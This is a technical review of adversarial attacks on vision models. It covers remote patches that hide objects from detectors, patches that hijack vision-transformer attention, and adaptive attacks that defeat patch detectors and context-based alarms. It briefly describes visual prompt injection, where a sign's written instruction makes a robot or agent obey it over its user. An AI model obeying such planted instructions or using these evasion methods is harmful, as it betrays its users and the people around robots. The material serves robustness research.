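# Attacks that exploit visual context in the perception of computer-use agents and robots

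## How vision models use context, and how an attacker can reach it

Computer vision models turn pixels into labels, descriptions or actions. They judge each part of an image partly by what surrounds it, so someone who controls a small region of a photograph, a web page or a room may be able to change what a model outputs about the rest. This problem has grown with the uses of these models. A computer-use agent reads screenshots and operates a computer by clicking, typing or issuing commands. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. A misread image can lead an agent to make a purchase or delete a file by mistake, or cause a robot to collide with something. "Context" here means everything in the model's input other than the object or screen element being judged, including the surrounding pixels, other objects and the earlier steps of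 a task.

### When the surroundings help and when they mislead

The textbook case is a blurred street scene in which observers report a car and a pedestrian. *The role of context in object recognition*, a 2007 review by Oliva and Torralba, describes how the pedestrian is actually the car's shape rotated by 90 degrees. Either blob is ambiguous in isolation. Observers rely on the street context, where cars are usually horizontal and people upright, so they identify the car correctly but mistake its rotated copy for a pedestrian. *Contextual Priming for Object Detection* (Torralba and Sinha, 2001) had used the example earlier, and noted that people recognise the rotated car correctly when the image is not blurred.

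Torralba and Sinha put the dependence into a formula. Write O for an object of some kind at some place, L for the image measurements at that place, and C for the measurements everywhere else. Then

P(O | L, C) = P(O | C) × P(L | O, C) / P(L | C)

P(O | C) is the expectation from the surroundings alone, and the fraction is the local evidence. Under blur, the local evidence fits a car and a pedestrian about equally well, so P(O | C) determines the answer. An attacker can therefore change C instead of touching the object, but this may fail when the local evidence is sharp, because it can outweigh P(O | C).

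Current models show a similar trade-off. In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) tested six vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and produce text. They replaced one object in a photograph, such as a laptop in an office, with objects that suited the scene more or less well, and asked the models to name the object in that spot. Accuracy was about 0.8 for the original object and about 0.4 for objects that suited the scene poorly. Moderate visual noise over the object cut accuracy to about 0.5 on the originals and to nearly zero on the replacements, even those that suited the scene. The more noise they put over the surroundings instead, the better the models named out-of-place objects.

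The noise probably helped mostly because it removed the office, which was misleading the models. But noise everywhere except one box also makes the box stand out, and moderate noise around the object helped in the other conditions too.

In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model. It missed a prominent train in a photo of an office and reported a ball on a baseball field that had none. For a more controlled comparison, they took 50 yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a picture, where the scene suggested the right answer. They then kept the pictures but changed the objects in the questions so that the scene suggested the wrong answer. For example, they asked about a vehicle that was present on a baseball field and a sheep that was absent from a field with a cow. The F1 scores of four models, averaged over yes and no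 answers so that guessing earns about 50, fell from 96–100 to 58–61.

Li and colleagues attribute the fall purely to the broken fit between object and scene, which seems premature. A different object also has a different size and position, and 50 pairs are too few to separate these causes. Their full benchmark has 2,000 questions, on which GPT-5 scored 78.6, but it draws the objects that are present from the smaller half of those in each image, so poor fit and small size go together by design.

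### How one part of an image reaches another

Many VLMs and VLAs take in images through a vision transformer, a design that *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced. It cuts the image into squares. A 224×224-pixel image cut into 16×16-pixel squares gives 14 rows of 14, or 196 squares. Each square holds 768 numbers (16 × 16 pixels in three colours). The network multiplies these numbers by a learned matrix and adds a vector that encodes the square's position. The resulting vector, called a token, represents the square from then on. A classifier adds one extra token to the 196 and computes the label from that token's final state.

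Every layer then updates each token with information from the others. The operation is attention, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, defined for text:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Three learned matrices turn each token into three vectors, called the query, key and value. The query represents what is relevant to the token being updated, the key represents what information a token can provide, and the value is the content it passes on. To update token 1, the network takes the dot product of that token's query with every token's key, which gives one matching score per token. It divides the scores by √d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors, because large scores would make training difficult. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive numbers that sum to one and determine how much each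 token contributes to the update. The new information for token 1 is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. The queries, keys and values of all tokens are stacked into the matrices Q, K and V so that the network can update every token at once. It runs this process several times in parallel, in units called heads.

Two properties of the formula matter for security. It has no distance term, so a square in the corner can contribute to a square at the opposite edge within a single layer. Its weights also sum to one, so a token whose key matches many queries takes weight away from all the others and can come to dominate. In trained networks, Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads spread their attention over most of the image even in the lowest layers, while others stayed local.

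In the older design, the convolutional network, each unit computes its output from a small window of the previous layer, often 3×3. Vaswani and colleagues note that a single layer does not connect all positions, but a stack of layers does. With 3×3 windows and no downsampling, a unit 20 layers up depends on a square 41 pixels wide. Downsampling between layers enlarges this square quickly, so the deep layers of a practical network depend on most of the image. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) showed for simplified networks that influence falls off from the centre of this area like a bell curve. The width of the region with real influence grows only with the square root of the number of layers, while the width of the full area grows in proportion to the number of layers. Similarly, *Do Vision Transformers See Like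 Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) reports that the effective area grows gradually in ResNets, a common convolutional family, whereas in vision transformers it is larger in the early layers and becomes much more global midway through the network.

Both designs let distant regions of an image interact, though they differ in how early and how strongly. Both are therefore vulnerable to a remote patch, which is an optimised patch, placed in the corner of a photograph for example, that changes how the model recognises an object the patch does not overlap. The bell curve offers less protection than it seems to, because it describes average influence over typical inputs, and an attacker searches for untypical ones.

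Attention weights are only partial evidence of what a model relies on. A high weight on a region shows that information flows from it, but not what later layers do with that information. In one small VLM, Merlo and colleagues measured the ratio of attention on the object to attention on its surroundings. Attention to the object was higher when the model answered correctly, but it was also higher for out-of-place objects than for fitting ones, even when the model misnamed them.

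### From a wrong reading to a wrong action

A computer-use agent works in a loop. Software takes a screenshot and gives it to the model, together with the user's task and usually some record of earlier steps. The model produces text describing an action, such as a click at certain coordinates. An action parser, which is ordinary software, converts the text into a command, and an execution layer carries it out. The screen changes, and the loop repeats with a new screenshot. Much of what appears on the screen, such as advertisements, product photos and posts, comes from strangers. To cause a particular click, an attacker has to make the model produce text that the parser accepts, which is a stricter requirement than making it mislabel a picture. A bad step can also affect later ones, because the record of it becomes context for the next step.

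A robot uses camera frames instead of screenshots. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo et al., 2026), a survey of 58 attacks and 61 defences, describes the general loop as a chain from instruction, memory and observation, through a model of the world, reasoning and a plan, to an action, which changes the scene that the camera records next. A vision-language-action model (VLA) combines the middle steps in one network, which takes a camera frame and an instruction and outputs a movement, often a short series of movements before the next frame. There may be no written plan to check. Errors can also compound, because a slightly wrong movement changes the view, which affects the next movement.

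### Patches, scene manipulations and distractors

An adversarial patch is a confined region of an image whose pixels an attacker has optimised to change a model's output. An example is a printed square of odd colours at the edge of a table that makes a robot arm miss the cup.

A scene manipulation is a deliberate change to the objects, text or layout in view that needs no optimised pixels. For example, an attacker puts up a sign with an instruction on it, and a delivery robot obeys the sign instead of its user. Attacks like this, which use readable instructions in an image or on a screen, are called visual prompt injection and may require no equipment beyond a pen.

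A distractor is irrelevant content that draws a model or agent away from its task, whether or not anyone intended or optimised it to do so. For example, a newsletter pop-up that leads a shopping agent away from the checkout is a distractor even if the shop only wanted subscribers. If an attacker puts up the pop-up, it is also a scene manipulation.

Liu and colleagues separate attacks that corrupt the raw signal from those in which the camera and model read the scene correctly but the system gives the text an authority it should not have. The two kinds need different defenses, so more robust perception helps against an adversarial patch but not against a sign that the robot has read correctly. Defending against the sign requires limiting how text in the environment can change the robot's behavior.

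### What the attacker needs, and what counts as success

An attacker with white-box access knows the model's weights and can compute gradients, which describe how the output would respond to a small change in each pixel. An attacker with black-box access sees only the outputs. Liu and colleagues add a gray-box level in between, for an attacker who knows, for example, the architecture. An attack transfers when it succeeds on a model, prompt or scene for which the attacker did not optimise it. Transfer matters because the weights of many commercial systems are secret. A common approach is therefore to optimise an attack against an open model and try it on the closed one.

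The perturbation budget is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. A budget of 8/255 permits a shift of 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which is hard to notice. Such limits come from the classic adversarial example, which *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) defines by three conditions: the classifier's answer changes, a human's answer does not, and the original and altered images stay within a set distance of each other in human perception. Patches usually have no such budget. They may take any colour, but the attacker has to keep their area small. An obvious patch meets the first two conditions but may not meet the third.

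Attack success rate is the share of trials that meet the attacker's goal, so it means little unless the goal is known. Liu and colleagues want separate rates for plans that contain the attacker's goal and for runs that achieve it. If 80 of 100 runs produce the attacker's plan and the robot completes it in 30, both 80% and 30% are attack success rates, but only the 30% measures what the robot physically did. They also want the robot's success rate on the same tasks without an attack, because if it drops the cup half the time anyway, those failures can be mistaken for the effect of an adversarial patch.

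Most patch attacks are variants of one optimisation problem. Let x be an image, δ the patch pixels, and m a mask that equals 1 where the patch goes and 0 elsewhere. The patched image is

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The attacker looks for the δ that minimises the average of loss(f(x′), y*), where f is the model and y* the output the attacker wants. If any error will do, the attacker maximises the loss on the correct output instead. Only pixels under the mask can change. The average runs over many images, and often over prompts, patch positions, lighting and camera angles, so that the patch works beyond the one picture on which the attacker made it. For a remote patch, the mask must not overlap the object.

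The usual solver is projected gradient descent, which computes how the loss changes with each permitted pixel and moves those pixels slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It then clips the pixel values back into the allowed range and repeats both steps many times.

The objective does not refer to context, and the search settles on whatever pixels lower the loss, so an attack can succeed without exploiting the model's use of context. A patch stuck on a stop sign may work by covering the letters. A patch in a photo may fool a classifier that gives the whole image one label because the patch is the most convincing object in it. A remote patch can't work by covering the object, but its success by itself shows only that the patch can affect the output, which both network designs allow anyway.

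Controls can help show why a patch works. If random pixels or an ordinary picture in the same place do as much damage, the optimisation did not matter. If plain changes to the surroundings, with no optimised pixels, produce the same error, that is evidence for context. Perhaps the most informative control is to train a network to rely less on each object's surroundings, check that it still recognises ordinary pictures, and test whether a new patch optimised against it still works.

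## A patch in the corner that hides objects elsewhere in the picture

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds in a picture and names it. In 2019, two groups showed that a patch can make a detector miss objects that the patch does not touch. Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, described a physical patch that suppressed virtually every object the YOLOv3 detector had found, even objects far from the patch. Soon afterwards, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, attacked the older YOLOv2 with patches that hid one category of the attacker's choice, such as trains, and were meant to leave other categories unaffected. They also investigated whether the detector's use of context caused this vulnerability.

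### How the patch works

YOLOv2 processes the whole image in one pass. It divides the image into a grid and predicts several boxes for each cell. For each box, it estimates P(object), the probability that the box contains any object, and P(category | object), for example the probability that the object is a train. The product of the two is the box's score.

Saha and colleagues pasted a 100×100-pixel patch near the top-left corner of 416×416-pixel photographs, covering less than 6% of the area. They used only photographs in which no object of the target category overlapped the patch. They started with a black patch and adjusted its pixels to lower P(category | object) in the grid cells that held the real objects, without targeting P(object). The attack requires white-box access to the detector.

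The researchers made a separate patch for each photograph. They also made one universal patch for each category, which they optimised on half of the photographs and tested on the other half. The universal patch is closer to what an attacker with a poster would need, because the same pixels have to work on scenes the attacker has never seen.

### Why false alarms on the patch don't count

The usual measure of a detector's performance is mean average precision (mAP). For each category, evaluators rank all the boxes the detector drew across the test images by its confidence in them. Here, a box counts as correct if the area it shares with the box around a real object of that category is at least half of the area the two boxes cover together. At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of boxes up to that point that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects those boxes have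 found. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is the mean of average precision over all categories.

Suppose the test images contain two trains, and the detector draws three "train" boxes that are, from the highest score down, correct, wrong and correct. Precision is 1 at the first train and 2/3 at the second, so average precision is about 83%. If a patch hides the second train, precision is still 1 at the first but counts as 0 for the missed train, so average precision falls to 50%. A patch that hides nothing but looks so much like a train that it gets the highest-scoring box would also lower average precision to 50%, because the list would become wrong, correct, wrong, correct, with precision of 1/2 at both trains.

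The patch that looks like a train lowers the score without exploiting context, since the detector has misread only the patch itself. Before computing mAP, Saha and colleagues therefore deleted every false positive that overlapped the patch. They also used a different set of photographs for each category, so their scores are not comparable with those in other papers for YOLOv2. *Carpet-bombing patch* (2022), a later paper on such attacks, attributes the success of earlier non-overlapping patches to false positives on the patch itself.

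### What the patch did

The universal patches cut mAP from 76.85 to 56.24. Patches optimised separately for each photograph cut it from 76.04 to 55.42. In that test, a white square or a square of random noise in the same place did not lower mAP (76.33 and 76.20). Smaller universal patches were much less effective. One of 50×50 pixels had almost no effect (76.47), and one of 75×75 pixels lowered mAP only to 72.25.

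The average hides large differences between categories. Aeroplanes fell from 79 to 30, trains from 88 to 42 and cats from 81 to 44, while dining tables lost almost nothing. A detector's reliance on typical surroundings does not seem to fully explain these differences. It could explain the drops for aeroplanes, which often appear with sky, and trains, which appear with rails. But cats can sit anywhere, and one would expect the detection of dining tables to depend heavily on chairs and rooms.

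Saha and colleagues point out that an attacker could print a patch and stick it on a wall or a bumper, but they pasted theirs into image files, always at the same spot, and tested them on the model they had optimised them against. Digital patches also reduced average precision on KITTI, a collection of street scenes filmed from a car, from 59.0 to 31.8 for cars and from 51.7 to 34.2 for pedestrians. These figures may understate the damage because the evaluation kept boxes with confidence scores as low as 0.005. A car whose score dropped from 0.9 to 0.1 still counted as found, although many practical systems would discard it.

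### Is context the cause?

A remote patch could hide an object in two ways. The detector may have learned which surroundings make a train likely, and may respond to the patch as it would to surroundings that make one unlikely. Or the patch may send strong, unusual signals through the network without resembling anything the detector learned about scenes. The patch's success alone doesn't show that context is the cause, but Saha and colleagues built several altered versions of YOLOv2 as defences, which help to distinguish the two explanations.

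| Version of YOLOv2 | mAP, clean | mAP, universal patch | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.85 | 56.24 | 20.6 |
| Late filters narrowed to 1×1 | 59.55 | 59.57 | 0.0 |
| Gradient penalty outside the box | 76.09 | 64.84 | 11.3 |
| Training on out-of-context objects | 65.67 | 60.35 | 5.3 |
| Training on patched images (30 steps per patch) | 70.47 | 50.47 | 20.0 |
| Training on patched images (2,000 steps per patch) | 64.01 | 41.55 | 22.5 |

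Narrowing the late filters to 1×1 stops those layers from mixing neighbouring positions and eliminates the attack's effect, so the patch's influence does travel through that mixing. This result can't separate the two explanations, because narrowing the filters blocks every kind of influence that travels this way. The detector also loses 17 points on clean images, but that loss doesn't measure how much context helped the detector because, as Saha and colleagues note, small filters also reduce the network's capacity and make large objects harder to detect.

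The gradient penalty is subtler. Let y be the confidence of a detection in box B, and let Aₖ(i, j) be the value of channel k at position (i, j) in the network's 16th layer. The influence of that position on the detection is

β(i, j) = Σₖ |∂y / ∂Aₖ(i, j)|

Dividing by the total over all positions gives shares that sum to one. Training rewards the network for keeping these shares inside B, so that each detection depends mainly on the area within its own box. Accuracy on clean images barely changed, and patches optimised against the new network did a little over half as much damage as before. This fits the context explanation, but the remaining damage is hard to interpret, because values inside the box at layer 16 already depend on pixels outside it, and because a derivative describes the effect of small changes, whereas a patch is a large one.

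The training on out-of-context objects is arguably better evidence, although Saha and colleagues emphasize it less. They cut objects out of some training photographs, pasted them into others, and trained an ordinary YOLOv2 on the result. This weakened the link between objects and scenes, but distant signals could still travel through the network as before. The patches lowered this detector's accuracy by 5 points, compared with 21 for the original. Its lower clean accuracy probably doesn't explain the smaller drop, because the two versions trained on patched images also had lower clean accuracy and lost as much as the original or more. Learned expectations about scenes therefore probably explain a good part of the attack.

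Results on a different task independently support the role of wide connections. In *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, Nakka and Salzmann (2019) attacked networks that label every pixel of a street scene. They made small changes only to static areas at least 100 pixels from any car, pedestrian or other moving object, and tried to make the network label those objects as background. The share of the objects' pixels that took the intended label was 0% on FCN, which labels each pixel using limited surroundings, and 60% and 65% on PSPNet and PSANet, which use information from much more of the image. Nakka and Salzmann conclude that more accurate networks are more sensitive to such attacks. But accuracy itself is probably not the cause, because DANet was about as accurate as FCN on clean images (0.67 against 0.66 on the standard overlap measure), and the same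 attack gave 43% of the objects' pixels the intended label.

### Looking for the patch

An optimised patch looks like noisy coloured texture, so an obvious defence is to detect that texture. Saha and colleagues trained a small network as a patch detector, and it flagged 98.27% of the attacked images. They then simulated an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence, by adding a second term to the patch's objective so that it was also optimised to fool the patch detector. The patch detector's accuracy fell to 5.54%, and the new patches hid objects nearly as well as the old ones (57.66 mAP instead of 56.24).

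A light blur over the whole image also helped only until the attacker accounted for it. The blur raised mAP under attack from 56.24 to 71.53, but mAP fell to 53.25 when the attacker included the blur in the optimisation. Masking defences, which try to cover the patch, also have to work against attackers who account for them. Saha and colleagues suggest that a defender could keep retraining the patch detector against new patches, but they did not try this.

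### Context as an alarm

If detectors encode which objects belong together, a defender can also use that information to notice an attack. *Connecting the Dots* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an attacker who alters a stop sign so that a detector labels it a speed limit sign. The zebra crossing next to the sign then looks out of place.

Their system, SCEME, starts with the regions that the detector Faster R-CNN proposes as possible objects. Each region exchanges information with all the others and with the scene as a whole, and SCEME records how this changes the region's features. For each category, a separate network called an autoencoder learns to compress and rebuild records taken from clean images. If a region is labelled "speed limit sign" but the speed-limit autoencoder rebuilds its record badly, the system raises an alarm.

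On COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, SCEME scored 0.959 against attacks that change an object's label. This is the probability that an attacked region gets a higher alarm score than a clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. A simpler check of which objects usually occur together scored 0.605. Without relations between regions, SCEME scored 0.901, so most of its power does not come from modelling context explicitly, though the features of a single region already contain some context. In a test on 1,000 altered stop signs, Li and colleagues caught 54% when they allowed false alarms on 0.1% of clean regions, and 89% when they allowed 5%. A picture has many regions, so a 5% rate could mean false alarms in most pictures.

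SCEME needs access to the internals of one particular detector. *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by checking only the detector's output. The method turns the detected objects and their rough positions into a sentence, masks one word at a time, and uses a language model to estimate how likely the masked word is given the others. The likelihood of the least likely word determines whether the method raises an alarm. With YOLO on COCO, it scored 0.86 on attacks that change an object's label but only 0.55 on attacks that hide objects, which is barely better than guessing.

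That weakness matters for the corner patch because the patch is meant to hide objects, and a street scene with one fewer pedestrian still looks ordinary. SCEME did far better on hidden objects (0.984 on COCO), but it scored 0.976 without the information about relations, so context hardly contributed. Neither system's tests included remote patches.

### Attacks that keep the scene plausible

Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their check misses a change that suits the scene, such as from a bus to a car, and argue that such errors tend to be less harmful. But attackers can also change the other detected objects until the whole list makes sense, so they aren't limited to errors that already suit the scene.

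Cai, Rane and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors*, treat a list of objects as plausible if every pair in it has appeared together in the training photographs. Suppose a picture shows a person, a crosswalk and a stop sign, and the attacker wants the detector to label the crosswalk a boat. The labels in this table come from the paper, and the counts are invented for illustration.

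| Times seen together | person | crosswalk | stop sign | boat | water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| person | – | 40 | 25 | 30 | 50 |
| crosswalk | 40 | – | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| stop sign | 25 | 20 | – | 0 | 0 |
| boat | 30 | 0 | 0 | – | 60 |
| water | 50 | 0 | 0 | 60 | – |

The original picture passes because its three pairs have counts of 40, 25 and 20. If the attacker changes only the crosswalk into a boat, the list becomes person, boat and stop sign. Boats and stop signs have a count of 0, so the check raises an alarm. The boat row shows that a boat can safely appear with a person or water, so the attacker also changes the stop sign into water. The pairs are now person–boat (30), person–water (50) and boat–water (60), and the list passes, although anyone looking at the photograph still sees a street.

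When several labels are safe, Cai and colleagues choose between them using a second table, measured in advance, of the chance of turning each kind of object into each other kind within the perturbation budget. They counted an attack as successful if the chosen object took the intended label and the full list passed the check. On 500 photographs with two to six objects each, at a budget of 20/255, their attack succeeded in 88.2% of cases with white-box access to Faster R-CNN, compared with 35.2% when all the objects were given random labels. On another detector, RetinaNet, the same images succeeded in 44.0% and 24.4% of cases. Random labels often fail the check by design, so these gaps mostly show how easily a planned attack passes it. They also assume that the attacker knows what kind of data the defender trained on.

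In one comparison, a plausible scene also helped to fool the detector itself, but added only a few percentage points to the success rate. *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* (Cai, Xie and colleagues, 2022) tested three attacks: one on the chosen object alone, one that also gave other objects random labels, and one that gave them plausible labels. For example, to turn a bird into a table, the third attack also turned another bird into a chair. An attack counted as successful if the chosen object took the wrong label, whatever happened to the other objects. On photographs from PASCAL VOC, the collection that Saha and colleagues used, and at a budget of 20/255, the average success rates over six detectors that the attacker had not optimised against were 29%, 40% and 46%. On COCO they were 19%, 28% and 30%. Most of the gain therefore came from changing other objects at all,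 perhaps partly because these attacks had several tries at the detector.

SCEME was also vulnerable. In *ADC*, a paper by many of the people who built SCEME, Yin, Li and colleagues (2021) first change the image to fool the detector, then work out which context records the autoencoders would accept, and finally adjust the pixels to produce those records along with the wrong label. On PASCAL VOC, an ordinary attack changed the label in 97.02% of cases, but only 19.92% of those got past SCEME. The adaptive attack changed the label in 88.63% of cases, and 90.51% of those got past. Overall success therefore rose from about 19% to 80%, even with an alarm threshold that wrongly flagged one clean image in ten. The adaptive attack was about as successful when the attacker knew the design of the defence but had to train a copy.

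In one example the detector labelled a car a TV monitor and part of the car park a table, which suggests that the attack works partly by making the whole scene look like a living room to the detector. When Yin and colleagues changed only the pixels of the target object, the label changed less often (66.74%), but 88.70% of the successful changes still got past SCEME. SCEME's autoencoders are neural networks too, and an attacker can apparently fool them without changing the rest of the scene.

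All of these attacks on context checks alter the image file, most of them across the whole picture. An attacker who can only put up a poster has far less control over the other objects, and ADC's success rate tended to fall as the number of objects grew. A context check may therefore still make physical attacks harder.

### What has changed since

Detectors have improved a great deal since YOLOv2, but they still depend on an object's surroundings. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) cut single objects out of photographs and placed them in front of other natural backgrounds. It tested five detectors, including the recent YOLO26M, RF-DETR and D-FINE. Three of the five use transformers, in which attention gives a distant patch a more direct way to affect how an object is detected. The number of missed objects rose by 90% to 227%, while false positives fell. The study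 used no optimised pixels, so it shows that these detectors depend on context, but not that they are vulnerable to patches.

Two findings by Zlotnikov and colleagues qualify the earlier work. Detection was best on backgrounds that were moderately typical for the object and became worse towards both extremes, so a table of how often things occur together is at best a rough guide to the context a detector uses. Training on objects in altered surroundings also improved accuracy on both ordinary and altered images, whereas similar training by Saha and colleagues lowered performance on clean images by 11 points. Making a detector rely less on context may therefore no longer require such a loss, though Zlotnikov and colleagues did not test whether their training still protects against a patch.

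Attackers no longer need white-box access to hide objects with a patch. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes an attack that uses only the detector's outputs to search for the patch's position, pixels and size together. In one comparison it suppressed the top category in 77.5% of images, with a median of 49 queries and a patch covering 8.3% of the image. But the search favours areas that contain objects, because patches tend to work better there, so its success is little evidence of how well a patch confined to the corner would work.

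## Patches that draw a vision transformer's attention to themselves

A vision transformer can carry the influence of a distant patch in a single layer, through its attention weights, whereas YOLOv2 needs many layers of small filters. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) introduced Attention-Fool, an attack on the attention weights. It optimises a patch so that most tokens in the image get most of their new information from the patch and little from the objects. The attack requires white-box access, and the patch is visible and has a fixed position.

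### How one token can take most of the attention

Suppose a patch covers exactly one of the 196 squares in a 224×224-pixel image. With the classifier's extra token, that leaves 196 other tokens. If the patch's key has a matching score of s with some query and all the other keys have a score of 0, the softmax gives the patch a weight of

w = eˢ / (eˢ + 196)

At s = 0, the patch gets 1/197 of the attention, or about 0.5%. It gets half when eˢ = 196, so s is about 5.3, and 99% when eˢ = 99 × 196, so s is about 9.9. Larger images offer little protection, because the weight depends on the exponential of the score. In a 384×384-pixel image, which has 576 other tokens, the patch needs scores of about 6.4 and 11 for the same shares.

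In a real image, some other tokens already have high scores, so the patch has to score even higher, and for many different queries at once.

### Why ordinary attacks neglect the attention weights

An ordinary patch attack follows the gradient of the model's error. The output of one attention head is A·X·W, where A contains the attention weights, X contains the tokens, and W turns tokens into values. By the product rule, a small change to the patch affects this output through both the values and the attention weights. Lovisotto and colleagues measured both effects, and the one through the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller, except in the last layers of some models. Gradient steps therefore mostly change the patch token's value and hardly change how much attention the token receives.

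This happens because the derivative of a softmax weight w with respect to its own score is w(1 − w). The derivative is about 0.005 when the patch has 0.5% of the attention, 0.25 when it has half, and about 0.01 when it has 99%. At the start, the gradient is therefore very small, even though a large increase in the score would have a large effect.

Attention-Fool avoids this by adding a loss on the scores before the softmax. For one head, with n queries qⱼ and the patch's key k*, the attacker maximises

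L = (1/n) Σⱼ (qⱼ · k*) / √d

The slope of this loss with respect to each score is always 1/n, however little attention the patch has. Lovisotto and colleagues combined the losses across heads and layers with a smooth maximum, which lets the optimisation concentrate on the heads that are easiest to mislead. They also rescaled the queries and keys in each head to an average length of one. Without this step the attack almost failed, and the standard model ViT-B still classified about 80% of images correctly. A variant of the loss raises only the score for the query from the extra token used for classification.

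Later work supports the choice to act before the softmax. In *Corrupting Attention*, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) attacked the attention of an object detector. A loss on the attention scores, before the softmax, reduced the detector's mAP from 42.1 to 0.97, while the equivalent loss on the attention weights, after it, reduced mAP only to 7.96.

### When one key can match every query

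It isn't obvious that a single key can match the queries of sky, grass and dog all at once. Lovisotto and colleagues studied this in a simulation with random tokens, in which the attacker could change only one of them. The attack succeeded if at least 95% of the queries gave that token at least 99% of their attention. Three conditions reduced the change it needed:

- larger weights in the matrices that produce queries and keys
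- longer query and key vectors
- token features whose average is further from zero

Larger weights amplify each small change, and longer vectors let more small changes add up in the dot product. In the simulation, the queries form one cluster and the keys another, and the clusters move apart as the average moves away from zero. When the clusters are far apart, all the queries lie in roughly the same direction from a key, so moving the key in that direction raises its score with all of them. If queries and keys were mixed together, moving a key towards some queries would move it away from others.

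Trained transformers seem to meet these conditions. Their vectors are long, and their normalisation layers usually leave the average away from zero. In the first layer of ViT-B, the combined query and key matrices stretch some vectors by a factor of about 61, compared with 0.8 before training. The factor falls to about 5 by the sixth layer. The simulation used much simpler matrices than a real network's, so it explains how the attack can work but doesn't predict how well it will work on a given model.

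### What the patches did

Lovisotto and colleagues placed a 16×16-pixel patch in the top-left corner of 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image-classification dataset. ViT-B's accuracy at 384×384 pixels fell from 86.4% to 1.9%, although the patch covered only 0.17% of the image.

Most of that fall doesn't depend on the new attention loss. An ordinary attack with momentum, which smooths the gradient over successive steps, reduced accuracy to 13.2%, and adding the attention loss reduced it by another 11 percentage points. The loss had less effect on DeiT-B, a model with the same basic design but a different training recipe. Adding it there lowered accuracy from 16.8% to 13.1% at 224×224 pixels and from 41.7% to 40.6% at 384×384. When the attacker wanted one particular wrong label, adding the attention loss made no consistent difference.

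The results on DETR are better evidence that attention matters. This detector passes an image through a convolutional network and gives the resulting features to a transformer. The researchers placed a 64×64-pixel patch, less than 0.64% of the image, near the top-left corner of each of 100 photographs from COCO. They designed it to make the detector treat every object as background. Like Saha and colleagues, they guarded against effects on the patch itself, here by ignoring boxes that the patch mostly covered. R50 is a smaller convolutional network than R101, and DC5 means that the transformer receives a finer grid of features.

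| DETR version | mAP, clean | Ordinary loss | Both losses | Attention loss alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R50 | 53.00 | 34.91 | 21.03 | 29.52 |
| DC5-R50 | 54.25 | 17.67 | 7.34 | 15.03 |
| R101 | 54.41 | 31.76 | 2.07 | 2.05 |
| DC5-R101 | 56.74 | 34.71 | 4.19 | 10.18 |

In the runs in the last column, the loss used only the attention scores in the transformer's first layer, with no labels or boxes. But these patches did more damage than patches trained with the ordinary loss, which directly targets the detector's output. On R101, adding the ordinary loss did not increase the damage. But the advantage depends on the model and the size of the patch. With a 48×48 patch, attacking attention alone was no better than the ordinary loss on R50 (42.19 against 42.08) and worse on DC5-R50 (32.60 against 27.69).

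Lovisotto and colleagues also tested whether the damage passed through the token they had targeted. The convolutional network spreads the patch's influence over several tokens, but they replaced only the targeted one with its version from the clean image. On R101, this raised mAP from 2.05 to 50.71 under the attention-only attack, but only from 31.76 to 33.35 under the ordinary attack. This is causal evidence that a single token carries nearly all the effect of an attention patch. However, the replacement restores the token's key and value together, so it can't show whether objects disappear because they lose attention or because the patch's value adds harmful content. Restoring the key and the value separately would distinguish these explanations.

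The attack exploits attention, the operation through which an object's surroundings influence how the model perceives it, but it doesn't depend on the model having learned which objects belong in which scenes. This makes it different from the corner patch on YOLOv2, where training on out-of-context objects removed much of the damage.

### Are transformers weaker than convolutional networks?

Early studies found transformers more robust than convolutional networks when an attacker slightly changed a whole image, but patches seemed to reverse the ranking. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, made the most careful comparison, because they trained the convolutional ResNets with exactly the same recipe as the DeiT transformers. They had found that normalisation techniques alone could substantially change a ResNet's vulnerability, so a comparison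 of published models may reflect differences in training rather than architecture. Optimising one of an image's 196 squares fooled DeiT-small on 61.5% of the images that both models had classified correctly, and ResNet50 on 30.6%. DeiT-small was more robust than ResNet50 to ordinary corruptions such as noise. With 96 squares corrupted, DeiT-small made errors on 7.4% of images and ResNet50 on 18.2%.

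*Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) attacks the square that already receives the most attention in the fifth layer, using a loss on the attention weights after the softmax. Against DeiT-B, adding this loss lowered accuracy only from 22.12% to 18.95%. Lovisotto and colleagues tried the same loss with their own optimiser and a fixed corner position, and DeiT-B kept 52.9% accuracy. They take this as confirmation that losses after the softmax are weak, but the difference between 18.95% and 52.9% suggests that the rest of the procedure matters at least as much as the loss.

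All the attacks in this table change one 16×16-pixel square.

| Attack | Measure | Transformer | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, any pixel values | Images fooled | DeiT-small: 61.5% | ResNet50: 30.6% |
| Gu and colleagues, budget of 8/255 | Images fooled | DeiT-tiny: 11.2% | ResNet18: 2.9% |
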